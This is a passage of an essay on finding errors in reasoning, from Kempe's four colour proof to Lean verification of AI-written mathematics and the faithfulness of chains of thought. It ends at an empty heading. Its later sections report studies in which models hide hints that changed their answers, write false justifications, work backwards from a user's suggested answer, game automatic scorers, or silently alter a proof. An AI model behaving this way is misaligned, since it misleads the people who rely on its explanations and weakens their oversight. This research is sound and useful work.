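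Kempe supposed that some maps need five colours and took one with the fewest regions. Any such map must have a region with at most five neighbours. He removed that region. The remaining map is smaller, so four colours are enough for it. He then had to put the region back and colour it with one of the four, which would show that the map hadn't needed five.

This is easy if the neighbours use three colours or fewer. Suppose there are four neighbours, coloured red, green, blue and yellow in clockwise order. We start at the red one and find every region we can reach by stepping only on red and blue regions. If this chain doesn't include the blue neighbour, we can swap red and blue throughout it, which turns the red neighbour blue and makes red available. If the chain does include the blue neighbour, it separates the green neighbour from the yellow one, so we can swap green and yellow on the green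 neighbour's side, which makes green available.

With five neighbours, two may share a colour, say green, and one swap may not free any colour. Kempe therefore made two swaps, one for each green neighbour. Either swap is harmless by itself, but the two chains can touch, and then a yellow region in one and a neighbouring red region in the other may both turn green. Percy Heawood pointed out the fault in 1890.

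Heawood also saw that Kempe's method, without the double swap, still proves that five colours are always enough. With five colours available, a region with five neighbours is a problem only when all five neighbours have different colours, and a single swap then fixes it. Kempe's chains were also important to the computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem in 1976.

This case strongly supports lines 2 and 3, because a reader found the faulty step and most of the work survived. But finding it took eleven years, and this wasn't the only such delay. Peter Guthrie Tait published a different proof in 1880, and Julius Petersen found its flaw in 1891. Both proofs were in print the whole time, so a step can be checkable for years without anyone checking it properly. Once a proof has been praised, each new reader also has less reason to check it carefully.

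Testing the theorem on maps would not have exposed Kempe's mistake, because the theorem is true and four colours would have been enough for every map anyone tried. The mistake made no difference to people who only wanted to colour maps, but it mattered to those who wanted to know that the result held for *all* maps or to use the double swap in another proof.

Frege's own project shows that repairs can also fail. His *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893 and 1903) was meant to derive arithmetic from a few laws of logic by gapless proofs. *Translators' Introduction* (2013), written for the first complete English edition, recounts that Bertrand Russell wrote to Frege about a contradiction in 1902, when the second volume was already in press. Frege traced it to his Basic Law V, which says roughly that two concepts have the same collection of instances if and only if exactly the same things fall under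 both. He proposed a replacement in an afterword, but it is inconsistent with the existence of even two different objects, so it could not support arithmetic, and he gave up the project late in life.

Yet much of the work was sound. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Theorem and Foundations for Arithmetic* (1998) explains, Frege used Law V to derive the principle that there are as many Fs as Gs if and only if the Fs and Gs can be paired off one to one. Given that principle, the rest of his derivation of arithmetic doesn't essentially need Law V. Logicians paid little attention to this until late in the twentieth century, so about eighty years passed between the letter that identified the error and a clear understanding of what could be kept.

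### What a check is worth, in numbers

Suppose each step in a 50-step chain has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the other steps. The chance that every step is right is 0.99^50, or about 60%. If a checker finds and repairs nine in ten errors, each step has only a 0.1% chance of remaining wrong, and the chance that the whole chain is right rises to about 95%. A second checker who catches nine in ten of the remaining errors would raise it above 99%.

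| Steps in the chain | No check | One check | Two independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 200 | 13% | 82% | 98% |

Checking matters more as chains get longer, which is the best support for line 1. But the calculation rests on assumptions that often fail.

Errors are rarely independent. For example, someone who misreads the question will get many steps wrong. If the average error rate stays at 1%, this clustering makes error-free chains more common than in the table, but chains with errors will contain more of them.

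Checkers aren't independent of each other either, and this is probably the most damaging failure. A second reader adds little if she finds the same steps convincing as the first did. Kempe's readers missed the same double swap for eleven years, so it would have been a mistake to treat their chances of catching it as independent.

The table also leaves out false alarms. Suppose our checker wrongly objects to 2% of good steps. In a chain of 50 steps, she will raise about one false alarm on average but catch only about 0.45 real errors, because each chain averages only half an error. More than two thirds of her objections would then be mistaken. If the author changes every step she objects to, some good steps will become bad ones.

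Some errors don't matter. Dan got the digit sum wrong but happened to reach the right answer about 391. If we only want the answer, we don't need to correct the mistake, but we do if we want to use the method again.

### Rewarding steps and rewarding answers

Developers can train a language model by rewarding correct final answers or correct intermediate steps. If locating errors is valuable, feedback on steps should teach the model more than feedback on answers, because it identifies where a solution went wrong.

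In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on final answers with feedback on reasoning steps, using GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic word problems. Feedback on answers alone produced about as many correct answers and took less human labelling. But to get correct steps, the researchers needed either human judgements of steps or a trained scorer that imitated them. Their best results cut the share of right answers that contained faulty reasoning from 14.0%, the previous best, to 3.4%. The share of wrong final answers fell much less, from 16.8% to 12.7%.

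Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found clearer evidence that step labels improve final answers in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), which used harder competition problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps in model-written solutions, stopping at the first mistake in each solution. The researchers trained one scorer on these labels and another on whether final answers were right. A model then wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and both scorers rated them. The highest-rated solution had the right answer 78.2% of the time with the scorer trained on steps and 72.4% with the one trained on answers, compared with 69.6% for a simple majority vote. Because the two scorers were trained on different sets of solutions, the researchers also ran a smaller comparison on matched data, and step labels again gave better results.

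Despite that lead, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 in mathematics mainly by rewarding right final answers. R1, released in January 2025, solved 97.3% of the same 500 problems, with one attempt at each. DeepSeek's researchers reported that they had tried scoring the steps and given up. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether one was correct, and a model trained with an automatic scorer tends to learn ways to score higher without reasoning better.

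Where a program can check the answer, models can apparently learn a great deal without anyone locating their errors. Proofs are different, because there may be no short answer to check. For DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, DeepSeek went back to judging the written argument. It trained one model to list the faults in a proof and grade it, added a check that those faults were real, and rewarded a proof-writing model according to the grades. With many attempts and rounds of checking, the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students. It had other advantages, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of finding errors, but it suggests that inspecting the reasoning still helps when the task is to produce the argument itself.

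### Right answers with wrong steps

Uesato's 14.0% came from school arithmetic. In harder mathematics, the gap between correct answers and correct working was larger, at least until recently. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov and colleagues gave reasoning models the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad and had expert judges grade the full proofs. These models already did well in competitions that mark only the final answer. On the proofs, every model scored below 5% except Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got about a quarter of the marks. The judges found that the models made unjustified assumptions and treated crucial steps as obvious.

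Those scores are now out of date. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each wrote proofs worth 35 of the 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The earlier result still shows why a record of right answers can mislead, since anyone who had judged the spring models by their answers would have thought them much better at proof than they were.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) applies this argument to testing. A model may get a question right because it has memorised the wording, because one option is strongly associated with the question, or because it has worked through a series of steps. The total score doesn't distinguish these cases, so a developer who wants to fix a model's failures learns little from it. The paper recommends grading written steps for whether they are valid and whether they faithfully show how the model got its answer.

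The paper defines reasoning as a search in which both the next step and the decision to stop depend on the results so far. This requires steps, but it doesn't require that people see them. The paper values visible steps because they give an evaluator something to debug, and this doesn't depend on the claim that reasoning must be visible to count as reasoning. It also gives an example of locating errors outside mathematics. Auditors have gone through popular tests question by question and found ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys. Correcting these can change the models' scores and even their ranking, without discarding the whole test.

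### Can models find the first wrong step?

If people can't read everything that models write, models may have to do much of the checking. In 2023, Tyen and colleagues tested how well models could find mistakes in written solutions to five tasks, such as sorting words and tracking objects that change places. Human annotators had marked the first mistake in each solution, if there was one. GPT-4, the best model they tried, located it correctly only a little over half the time, although the mistakes were fairly plain.

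The researchers then told a model where the first mistake was. The model kept everything before that point, rewrote the faulty step, and continued from there. Its results improved on all five tasks. So these models could repair an error that somebody else had found, but were bad at finding errors themselves.

ProcessBench, a test that Alibaba's Qwen team published in December 2024, shows how quickly the second part changed. It has 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics, and a model must identify the earliest wrong step or report that there is none. The score combines accuracy on flawed and sound solutions, so a model can't do well by marking every solution as flawed. GPT-4o scored 61.9 out of 100, while o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, scored 87.9. The Qwen team also found that as problems got harder, solutions with correct answers were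 more likely to contain errors, which a check of the answer alone would have missed.

Models' solutions have become harder to check since then. Researchers at Salesforce built *Hard2Verify* (2025) from recent models' attempts at new, open-ended mathematics problems, and people spent more than 500 hours labelling the steps. The researchers tested 29 automatic checkers and found that all but a few of the openly available ones did worse than the leading companies' models. A checker's score on old solutions is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on new ones. The best checkers are also often similar to the models that wrote the solutions, which makes them more likely to miss the same errors.

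### When every step is sound

A chain of reasoning can pass a check of every step and still be useless. Suppose a doctor correctly calculates the dose of a drug for a patient's weight, age and kidney function, but the patient doesn't have the disease the drug treats. A colleague who checks the calculation will find nothing to correct, because the error is in the earlier decision to prescribe that drug.

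Frege would say to write that decision down. If the page begins "the patient has pneumonia", the colleague can question it, just as Frege could question Law V once he had stated it. This helps, so there is good reason to ask for assumptions as well as steps. But it only works for assumptions the writer notices, and nobody can list every illness she failed to consider.

Checking line by line may even make such mistakes easier to miss. Couturat asks whether Leibniz's method sacrifices too much, since someone who manipulates symbols by rule stops attending to what they mean. Leibniz accepted this because he thought nobody could complete a long deduction while thinking about the meaning of every sign. Ignoring meaning also has a benefit, since a conclusion that sounds sensible can't hide a gap in the rules. That seems right, but it is less reassuring when a flawless calculation is for the wrong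 disease, because somebody has to stop and ask whether the result makes sense.

Another difficulty is that much good judgement doesn't come in steps. A chess player who recognises a winning position may have no steps to write down, and if we insist on them, we may get a derivation like Cora's. Leibniz thought that even in politics and medicine, people could use his symbols to work out at least what was most probable from the available facts. Frege thought Leibniz had underestimated the difficulties. He compared his own notation to a microscope, which is better than the eye when a scientist needs fine detail but useless for everything else.

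People can sometimes locate errors without any steps to check, by comparing many judgements with their outcomes. For example, an experienced nurse may be able to tell at a glance which patients are about to get worse, but not be able to say how. If the hospital records her predictions and what happened, it may find that she is usually right about adults and often wrong about infants. It can then rely on her for adults and get a second opinion on infants. But this requires many cases with known outcomes, and the hospital still can't tell from the record whether she is wrong about a particular patient.

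## Reliable answers whose steps no one can follow

If a nurse's predictions have long been accurate, a hospital can rely on them without knowing how she makes them. Perhaps people could rely on a language model in the same way, if its record were good enough. Mathematicians have argued about a version of this question since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof of the four color theorem that nobody could read from beginning to end.

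### A proof too long to read

To prove the four colour theorem, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken began as Kempe had, by supposing that some maps need five colours and considering the smallest of them. They listed 1,834 arrangements of neighbouring regions and showed that this smallest map would have to contain at least one. They also showed that if a map containing one of these arrangements needs five colours, then so does some smaller map. This contradicts the assumption that they had started with the smallest, so four colours are always enough.

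People checked by hand that the list of arrangements was complete, in an argument that filled more than 400 pages of microfiche. A computer checked each arrangement. This took over a thousand hours, and no person could have repeated it.

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko questioned whether Appel and Haken's computer-assisted argument for the four-color theorem was a proof. He held that a proof must be convincing to a rational person, *surveyable*, so that mathematicians can go through it and verify it, and *formalizable*, so that it depends only on logical relations between its statements. In his view the argument wasn't surveyable, because the computer's part was an experiment that filled a gap in the deduction. He argued that anyone who accepts the theorem has changed what they mean by "proof", though he didn't say that people should reject it.

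In a 1980 reply to Tymoczko, Paul Teller distinguished verifying a proof from what makes it a proof. On this view, mathematicians who let a computer check a proof have changed their methods but not their concept of proof. He added that surveyability depends on the reader, and nobody thinks a proof stops being a proof when students can't follow it. Teller seems to be right about the concept, for the same reason that counted against the constitutive claim earlier. But Tymoczko was right that people's grounds for believing the theorem had changed, since they now included the belief that a machine had worked properly.

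Ulrich Schmidt, a student in Aachen, went through about 40% of the hand-checked part for his master's thesis and found a significant error, which Appel and Haken later corrected, so the computer was not the obvious weak point. In 2005 Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner wrote a complete proof in Coq that covered both parts. Coq is a *proof assistant*, a program in which people write proofs in a formal language so that a small component, the *kernel*, can check every step. Nobody can survey this proof either, but experts can study the kernel, and they no longer have to trust the programs that checked the arrangements.

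### A test with a known error rate

Appel and Haken's computer carried out a deduction, though a very long one. The Miller–Rabin test, which dates from the late 1970s, gives evidence that a number is prime without deducing that it is. It is useful for numbers with hundreds of digits, where trying one prime after another would take far too long. To test an odd number *n*:

- Subtract 1 from *n* and halve the result until it is odd. Call the odd number *d*.
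- Pick a number at random between 1 and *n* − 1, called the *base*. Raise it to the power *d* and take the remainder on division by *n*. If this is 1 or *n* − 1, then *n* passes the round.
- If not, square the remainder and again take the remainder on division by *n*. Repeat this until there has been one squaring fewer than there were halvings. If *n* − 1 turns up, *n* passes. If it never does, *n* is certainly not prime.

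For 391, we halve 390 once and get 195. Dividing 2^195 by 391 leaves 348, which is neither 1 nor 390, so we know that 391 isn't prime without having found a factor. For 397, we halve 396 twice and get 99. Dividing 2^99 by 397 leaves 63, and dividing 63², or 3,969, by 397 leaves 396, so 397 passes the test.

A prime passes with every base, while a composite number (a product of smaller whole numbers) passes with at most a quarter of them. The chance that a composite passes twenty rounds with independently chosen bases is therefore at most (1/4)^20, or about one in a trillion.

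The chance that a number which has passed is composite differs from that figure, because it also depends on how rare primes are. Only about one in 115 odd 100-digit numbers is prime. If we pick an odd 100-digit number at random and it passes twenty rounds, the chance that it is composite is at most about one in ten billion.

Mathematicians don't count this as a proof. Don Fallis argued in 1997 that they have no epistemic reason to refuse such evidence, meaning no reason to do with finding out what is true. They already accept long proofs that are much more likely to contain a mistake, and proofs that give little insight into why a theorem holds, such as Appel and Haken's. He concluded that neither the risk of error nor a lack of insight justifies the refusal. Fallis challenges them to name something that every accepted proof provides and twenty rounds of the test don't.

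Kenny Easwaran argued in 2009 that mathematicians want proofs to be *transferable*, so that an expert can become convinced just by considering the steps. The Miller–Rabin primality test fails this requirement. The number 2,047 is composite (23 × 89), but it passes the test with 242 of the 2,046 possible bases. A dishonest author could pick twenty of those, print the calculations and claim to have chosen the bases at random. The arithmetic would all be correct, but the evidence depends on how the author chose the bases, and a reader can't see that on the page.

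The reader could choose her own bases and run the test again. That would give her excellent evidence, but it would come from her own experiment rather than the author's page. By contrast, a reader can check "17 × 23" by multiplying the two numbers, without knowing anything about Ann.

Fallis and Easwaran can both be right. Someone who has honestly run the test is justified in believing the result, and a community that publishes only transferable proofs has some protection against careless and dishonest authors. That protection is a good reason to want the steps written down, but it doesn't show that a belief without them is unjustified.

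### The clairvoyant

Philosophers have had the same argument about knowledge in general. In 1979 Alvin Goldman defended *reliabilism*, the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. On this view, a child with good eyesight who sees a dog in the garden is justified in believing it is there, even if she knows nothing about how eyes work.

Laurence BonJour objected in 1980 with the case of Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects. Norman has no evidence that such a power exists or that he has it. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York, and he is right. BonJour thought Norman was irrational because, as far as Norman can tell, the belief is only a hunch. If so, reliability isn't enough, and a person also needs some reason to think the belief is likely to be true.

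A good track record can be a reason to trust an answer even when no one can follow the steps behind it. Suppose Norman, BonJour's clairvoyant, had written down his last 200 hunches about the President and compared them with the newspapers, and 198 had been right. He would still have no idea how he did it, but he would have a good reason to trust the next one. So BonJour's objection counts against someone who relies on a model that happens to be reliable without any evidence that it is, but not against someone who relies on it after looking at its record.

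Another problem affects both Goldman's view and the improved Norman, because we can describe the process behind any belief in many ways. We could classify the hunch behind Norman's latest belief as one about the President, one about a public figure, or one he had on a Tuesday. He may be very reliable for one of these kinds of hunch and unreliable for another. To use a track record, we have to decide which past cases are like the present one.

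### When the next question is different

Suppose a model correctly answers 1,000 questions picked at random from a large collection of exam papers. If it were wrong on 0.3% of the questions in the collection, it would have only about a 5% chance of getting all 1,000 right. We can therefore be fairly confident that its error rate on those papers is lower than 0.3%, but the calculation doesn't apply to questions from anywhere else.

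A pattern can hold in an enormous number of tested cases and still fail in others. Carl Friedrich Gauss found a formula that estimates how many primes there are up to a given number, and the estimate is slightly too high for every number anyone has tried. In 1914 J. E. Littlewood proved that it is sometimes too low, and that it switches between too high and too low infinitely many times. Later calculations showed that the first switch comes somewhere below 1.4 × 10^316, and nobody could have discovered the switching by checking more cases.

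Miller–Rabin doesn't have this weakness. Its bound of one quarter is proven for every composite number, including numbers unlike any tested before. The randomness comes from the choice of bases, so the bound doesn't depend on how the numbers were selected. No comparable theorem bounds how often a language model is wrong.

We want to know whether the method that gave the right answers so far will work on a new question. Two solvers could correctly classify every number up to 400 as prime or not, one by dividing by each prime in turn and the other by memorising a list. Their records would be identical, but only the first could work out that 10,403 is 101 × 103 and therefore not prime. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, similarly told Quanta Magazine that people want an AI system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not they call it reasoning.

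Reading the first solver's page would help to tell the two solvers apart, if the page faithfully reports what the solver did. Testing both on larger numbers would also help. A good record on deliberately unfamiliar questions is therefore stronger evidence than a longer record on familiar ones.

### What a formal check guarantees

OpenAI's unit distance result of May 2026 concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Bubeck dismissed Quanta Magazine's suggestion that a proof assistant might have verified it, saying "when humans reason, we don't use Lean". Mathematicians therefore had to check the result. OpenAI had written in February, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), that the correctness of research-level arguments is hard to establish without expert review.

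Experts can't review everything that models now write, so companies increasingly supply proofs in Lean, a proof assistant. According to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages, since a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Lean has had a bug that affected the soundness of its checks.

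If the check succeeds and the kernel is sound, the formal statement follows from the axioms. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* lists what outsiders need to confirm first. The whole project must compile without errors, the compiled files must include the one with the main theorem, and the proof must use no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. The last condition rules out proofs that depend on a false axiom added by the author, or on the word "sorry" written in place of a missing proof.

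People must also confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant, which the kernel cannot check. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* for any power *n* of 3 or more. Buzzard wrote two lines of Lean that appear to state this for the natural numbers. But in Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

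Nobody could prove that false statement, so people would discover the mistake. A mistake that made a theorem easier to prove would be more dangerous, because the proof would succeed and people would think they had proved the harder theorem. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call this danger *specification risk* and leave it to people to deal with.

The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a kind of algebraic structure. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. He considers the proof's existence by far the best evidence that the statement is right.

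### The 722 manuscripts and the Riemann hypothesis

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had largely written. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and grouped the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

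On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, and revised 14 others to fix proofs, hypotheses, citations and other details. None of the withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code. The 17 make up about 2% of the release, but that isn't an error rate, since some of the revisions were minor and mathematicians hadn't checked all the other manuscripts.

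Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but expects some of the proofs without Lean code to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Judging the model by its record requires these failures too, because a list of successes doesn't show which kinds of problem it tends to get wrong.

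Lean code didn't settle everything either. Buzzard counted 290 theorems that came with it, and in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which has been open since 1960, but the accompanying code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard had no reason to expect the other results to fail his tests. But he stressed that nobody had yet systematically run the tests on many of them.

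Even when a formal proof is valid and proves the right theorem, the written proof it was based on may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write this argument in Lean, the chatbot corrected the factorisation without saying so and returned a valid proof.

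They also found mismatches in a much more important case. In September OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. One estimate in the written paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and reaches its bound by a different calculation. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean code verifies the theorem but not the paper's own argument, though they don't claim that the paper is wrong. Anders Hansen believes that the code contains a solution, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

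The clearest independent verification came in November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the formal statement for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

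Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own check and found no errors, as he reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He ran it with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model had found the proof, but the result came from Lean's kernel and a second, independently written one, and anyone can repeat the check with the scripts he published.

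By Tymoczko's standard, Alpöge's proof is convincing and fully formal but unsurveyable. Every step is written down and a program has checked each one, so people have to rely on the kernels, which are small enough for experts to study, and on their own reading of the statement. If Claude had given only an answer, they would have to rely on its past successes.

Most people who believe the Riemann Hypothesis still can't say why it is true. Alpöge admitted that he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics" (Mint, *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Rubinstein has begun a readable account, but his 265-page draft of 22 November derived the hypothesis from thirteen other claims without fully proving any of them.

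Human-readable steps are still worth having here because mathematicians want to understand the ideas and use them elsewhere. The steps are no longer needed for finding errors, which the kernels do better. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, welcomed OpenAI's October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture because it simplified his own work. But he didn't know whether anybody understood it, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article.

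If a proof hasn't been formally checked and outsiders can't read it, they can only decide whether to trust its source. In late October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework behind particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. The company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Mathematicians outside the committee couldn't test the claim, and the company's earlier successes gave them only modest reason to believe it, since the problem was unlike most of those the model had solved.

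### Judging by results

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the usual example of a useful system whose steps nobody can follow. Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that it relies on very complex statistical associations that seem to work, but "we don't know what they are". Biologists use AlphaFold's predictions anyway. Bubeck wants people to take a similar attitude to reasoning models. He says OpenAI is trying to build models that solve important problems and speed up research.

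This argument is serious because AlphaFold has done well on a demanding test. Every two years, the organisers of a contest called CASP ask for predictions of protein structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so nobody can have memorised the answers. In 2020, AlphaFold's predictions were often about as accurate as the experiments. Biologists also have some idea of when its predictions are less reliable, since it does worse on proteins with few known relatives. A laboratory can test a prediction when it matters enough.

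Most questions people ask a language model aren't like that. Suppose a tenant asks a model whether to accept her landlord's offer or go to court. If she accepts, she won't find out what a judge would have decided. No contest has scored the model on hundreds of disputes like hers with known right answers, and no kernel can check legal advice. The same goes for a question about whether a new policy will reduce poverty over thirty years. If anyone ever learns whether the model's answer was right, it will be too late to be useful.

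A strong record in mathematics doesn't help the tenant much either. Kambhampati thinks models have improved steadily at code and mathematics because programs can check their answers during training. If he is right, the record is strongest on questions whose answers people could check anyway, which is where they need it least. Mitchell wants models to get the right answer for the right reason, and that standard also applies to questions whose answers can't easily be checked.

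If the explanation that comes with the advice says that the tenant's lease lacks a clause the law requires, she can check the lease. But if something else led the model to its advice and the explanation is merely plausible, she could confirm every line and still not know what the advice was based on.

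## Whether the written steps are the ones that produced the answer

Suppose the tenant notices that the model's explanation gives her notice period as one month, when her lease requires two. If the model based its advice to settle on the shorter period, pointing out the mistake may change the advice. But the model may have advised her to settle because her question made it obvious that she wanted to. In that case, correcting the notice period will improve the explanation without changing the reason for the advice, and another tenant whose question shows the same wish will probably get the same answer.

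So readable steps are not enough to support the value claim. People can find errors in any steps they can read, but an error explains a wrong answer only if the step containing it helped produce that answer. This matters little to someone checking a published proof, but anyone who wants to know why a model went wrong, or whether it will do so again, needs a faithful explanation.

### Four conditions

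No explanation could report all of the billions of operations behind each word. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, ask only that it identify the important causes and describe correctly how they led to the answer. They divide this into four conditions:

- **Causal relevance.** Each step makes a difference to the answer. If Ann adds to her page that 23 is also prime, the line is true but irrelevant, because 17 × 23 wouldn't be prime whatever kind of number 23 was.
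- **Causal dependence.** The answer rests on the steps and not on something else. Suppose a model has to find the perimeter of a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, and somebody adds the false line "5 + 12 + 13 = 32" to the question. The model may copy the 32 and present it as the result of its own addition.
- **Completeness.** The explanation leaves out no important cause. If Ann tried 17 first because she had glimpsed "17 × 23" on a colleague's notepad, her division still led to her answer, but a page showing only the division is incomplete.
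- **Soundness.** The steps meet the standards for good reasoning in their subject, such as the rules of logic or the requirements of the law.

Soundness doesn't seem to belong on this list. Dan's page about 391 is faithful even though his digit sum is wrong. Barez and colleagues write that soundness is "not a strict requirement", since a model can itself reason badly, but this conflicts with their claim that all four conditions are jointly necessary. They include soundness because people sometimes want a model whose decision process is good enough to learn from. That is a reason to want sound reasoning, but a report of unsound reasoning can still be accurate.

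Requiring faithful explanations to be sound would also defeat the purpose of reading them to find errors, because no faithful explanation could then contain an error. The value claim needs only the other three conditions.

### Hints that change the answer

Researchers can test whether an explanation is complete by introducing a cause of the answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with multiple-choice questions. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team rearranged the options in the prompt so that the right one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models never mentioned the position in their chains of thought, which contained detailed arguments for whichever option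 they had picked.

Those models are long obsolete, and neither was a reasoning model. In April 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on two reasoning models. They added hints about the answers to questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026), the researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints suggested. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers without mentioning the hints.

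The percentages depend heavily on the set-up. Barez and colleagues cite another 2025 study, by Chua and Evans, in which R1 mentioned the hints 59% of the time, so neither 39% nor 59% measures R1's faithfulness in general. In the same study, DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, mentioned them only 7% of the time. Training a model to write long chains of thought may therefore make it more likely to mention what influenced it, although R1 still left out the hint about four times in ten.

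A hint can also affect the steps themselves. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a trigonometry problem and suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in which a cosine came to 0.8, which led to 4. By tracing the hidden computation, the researchers found that the model had worked backwards from the suggested answer and chosen 0.8 to reach it. If the cosine is wrong, a reader with a calculator can find the error, but she will take it for a slip in trigonometry. Correcting it won't change the model's deference to the user, which caused the error.

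### What a missing hint doesn't show

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that researchers have read too much into these results. A chain of thought compresses much parallel computation into a single sequence of text, so it has to leave things out. A chain that doesn't mention the hint is incomplete, but the steps it does contain may still have helped produce the answer.

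Zaman and Srivastava first repeated the hint test on three small models. Some prompts included a Stanford professor's opinion about the answer, some gave the answer in a line of metadata, and some marked it with black squares. At least 80% of the chains of thought did not mention the hint that had changed the answer. They then ran other tests on those chains.

In one test, researchers replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. This changed the answer in more than a fifth of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one setting. In another test, they trained the model to unlearn one written step at a time and checked whether its answer changed. For one of the small models, at least half of the chains they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned.

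Their most informative test separates two ways a hint can change a model's answer. Suppose a model answers A, but switches to C after reading that a professor favours C. The hint may have changed the answer directly, or it may have led the model to write different steps, which then led to C. To measure the second effect, the researchers placed the steps written with the hint under the original question, without the hint, and measured the probability of C. It rose, even though these steps never mentioned the professor. The steps therefore contributed to the answer, rather than only justifying one the model had already reached.

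This is good evidence that some chains of thought affect the answer even when they leave out something that influenced it. But it doesn't help the reader much, because she still can't tell from the text that the professor's opinion mattered. Similarly, a student who looks up the answer at the back of the book and then works out how to reach it may write steps that do lead there, but her teacher still needs to know that she looked it up. Zaman and Srivastava call an explanation with this kind of omission incomplete rather than unfaithful, while Barez and colleagues count completeness as part of faithfulness, so their disagreement is partly about what "faithfulness" means.

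Another of their arguments is weaker. They had each model write 128 chains of thought per question and estimated how likely it was that at least one in a group of 16 would mention the hint. For one model and the professor hint, this was close to 90%, and they take the increase as a sign that the model tends to leave the hint out only for brevity. But if a model mentioned the hint in 13% of its chains, the chance that at least one of 16 would mention it would be 1 − 0.87^16, or about 89%. A user normally sees one chain, and most of the time it wouldn't mention the hint. For the other two models the figure stayed below 50%, and for the metadata and black squares the extra attempts made little difference.

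The study also used a language model to judge whether each chain mentioned the hint. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated the dots and unlearning tests on chains that contained no words from the hint, and their conclusions held. They also repeated parts of the work on two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and the reasoning model Qwen3-32B. In these models too, unmentioned hints often influenced the answer through the written steps, though not with every kind of hint.

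### Changing the steps

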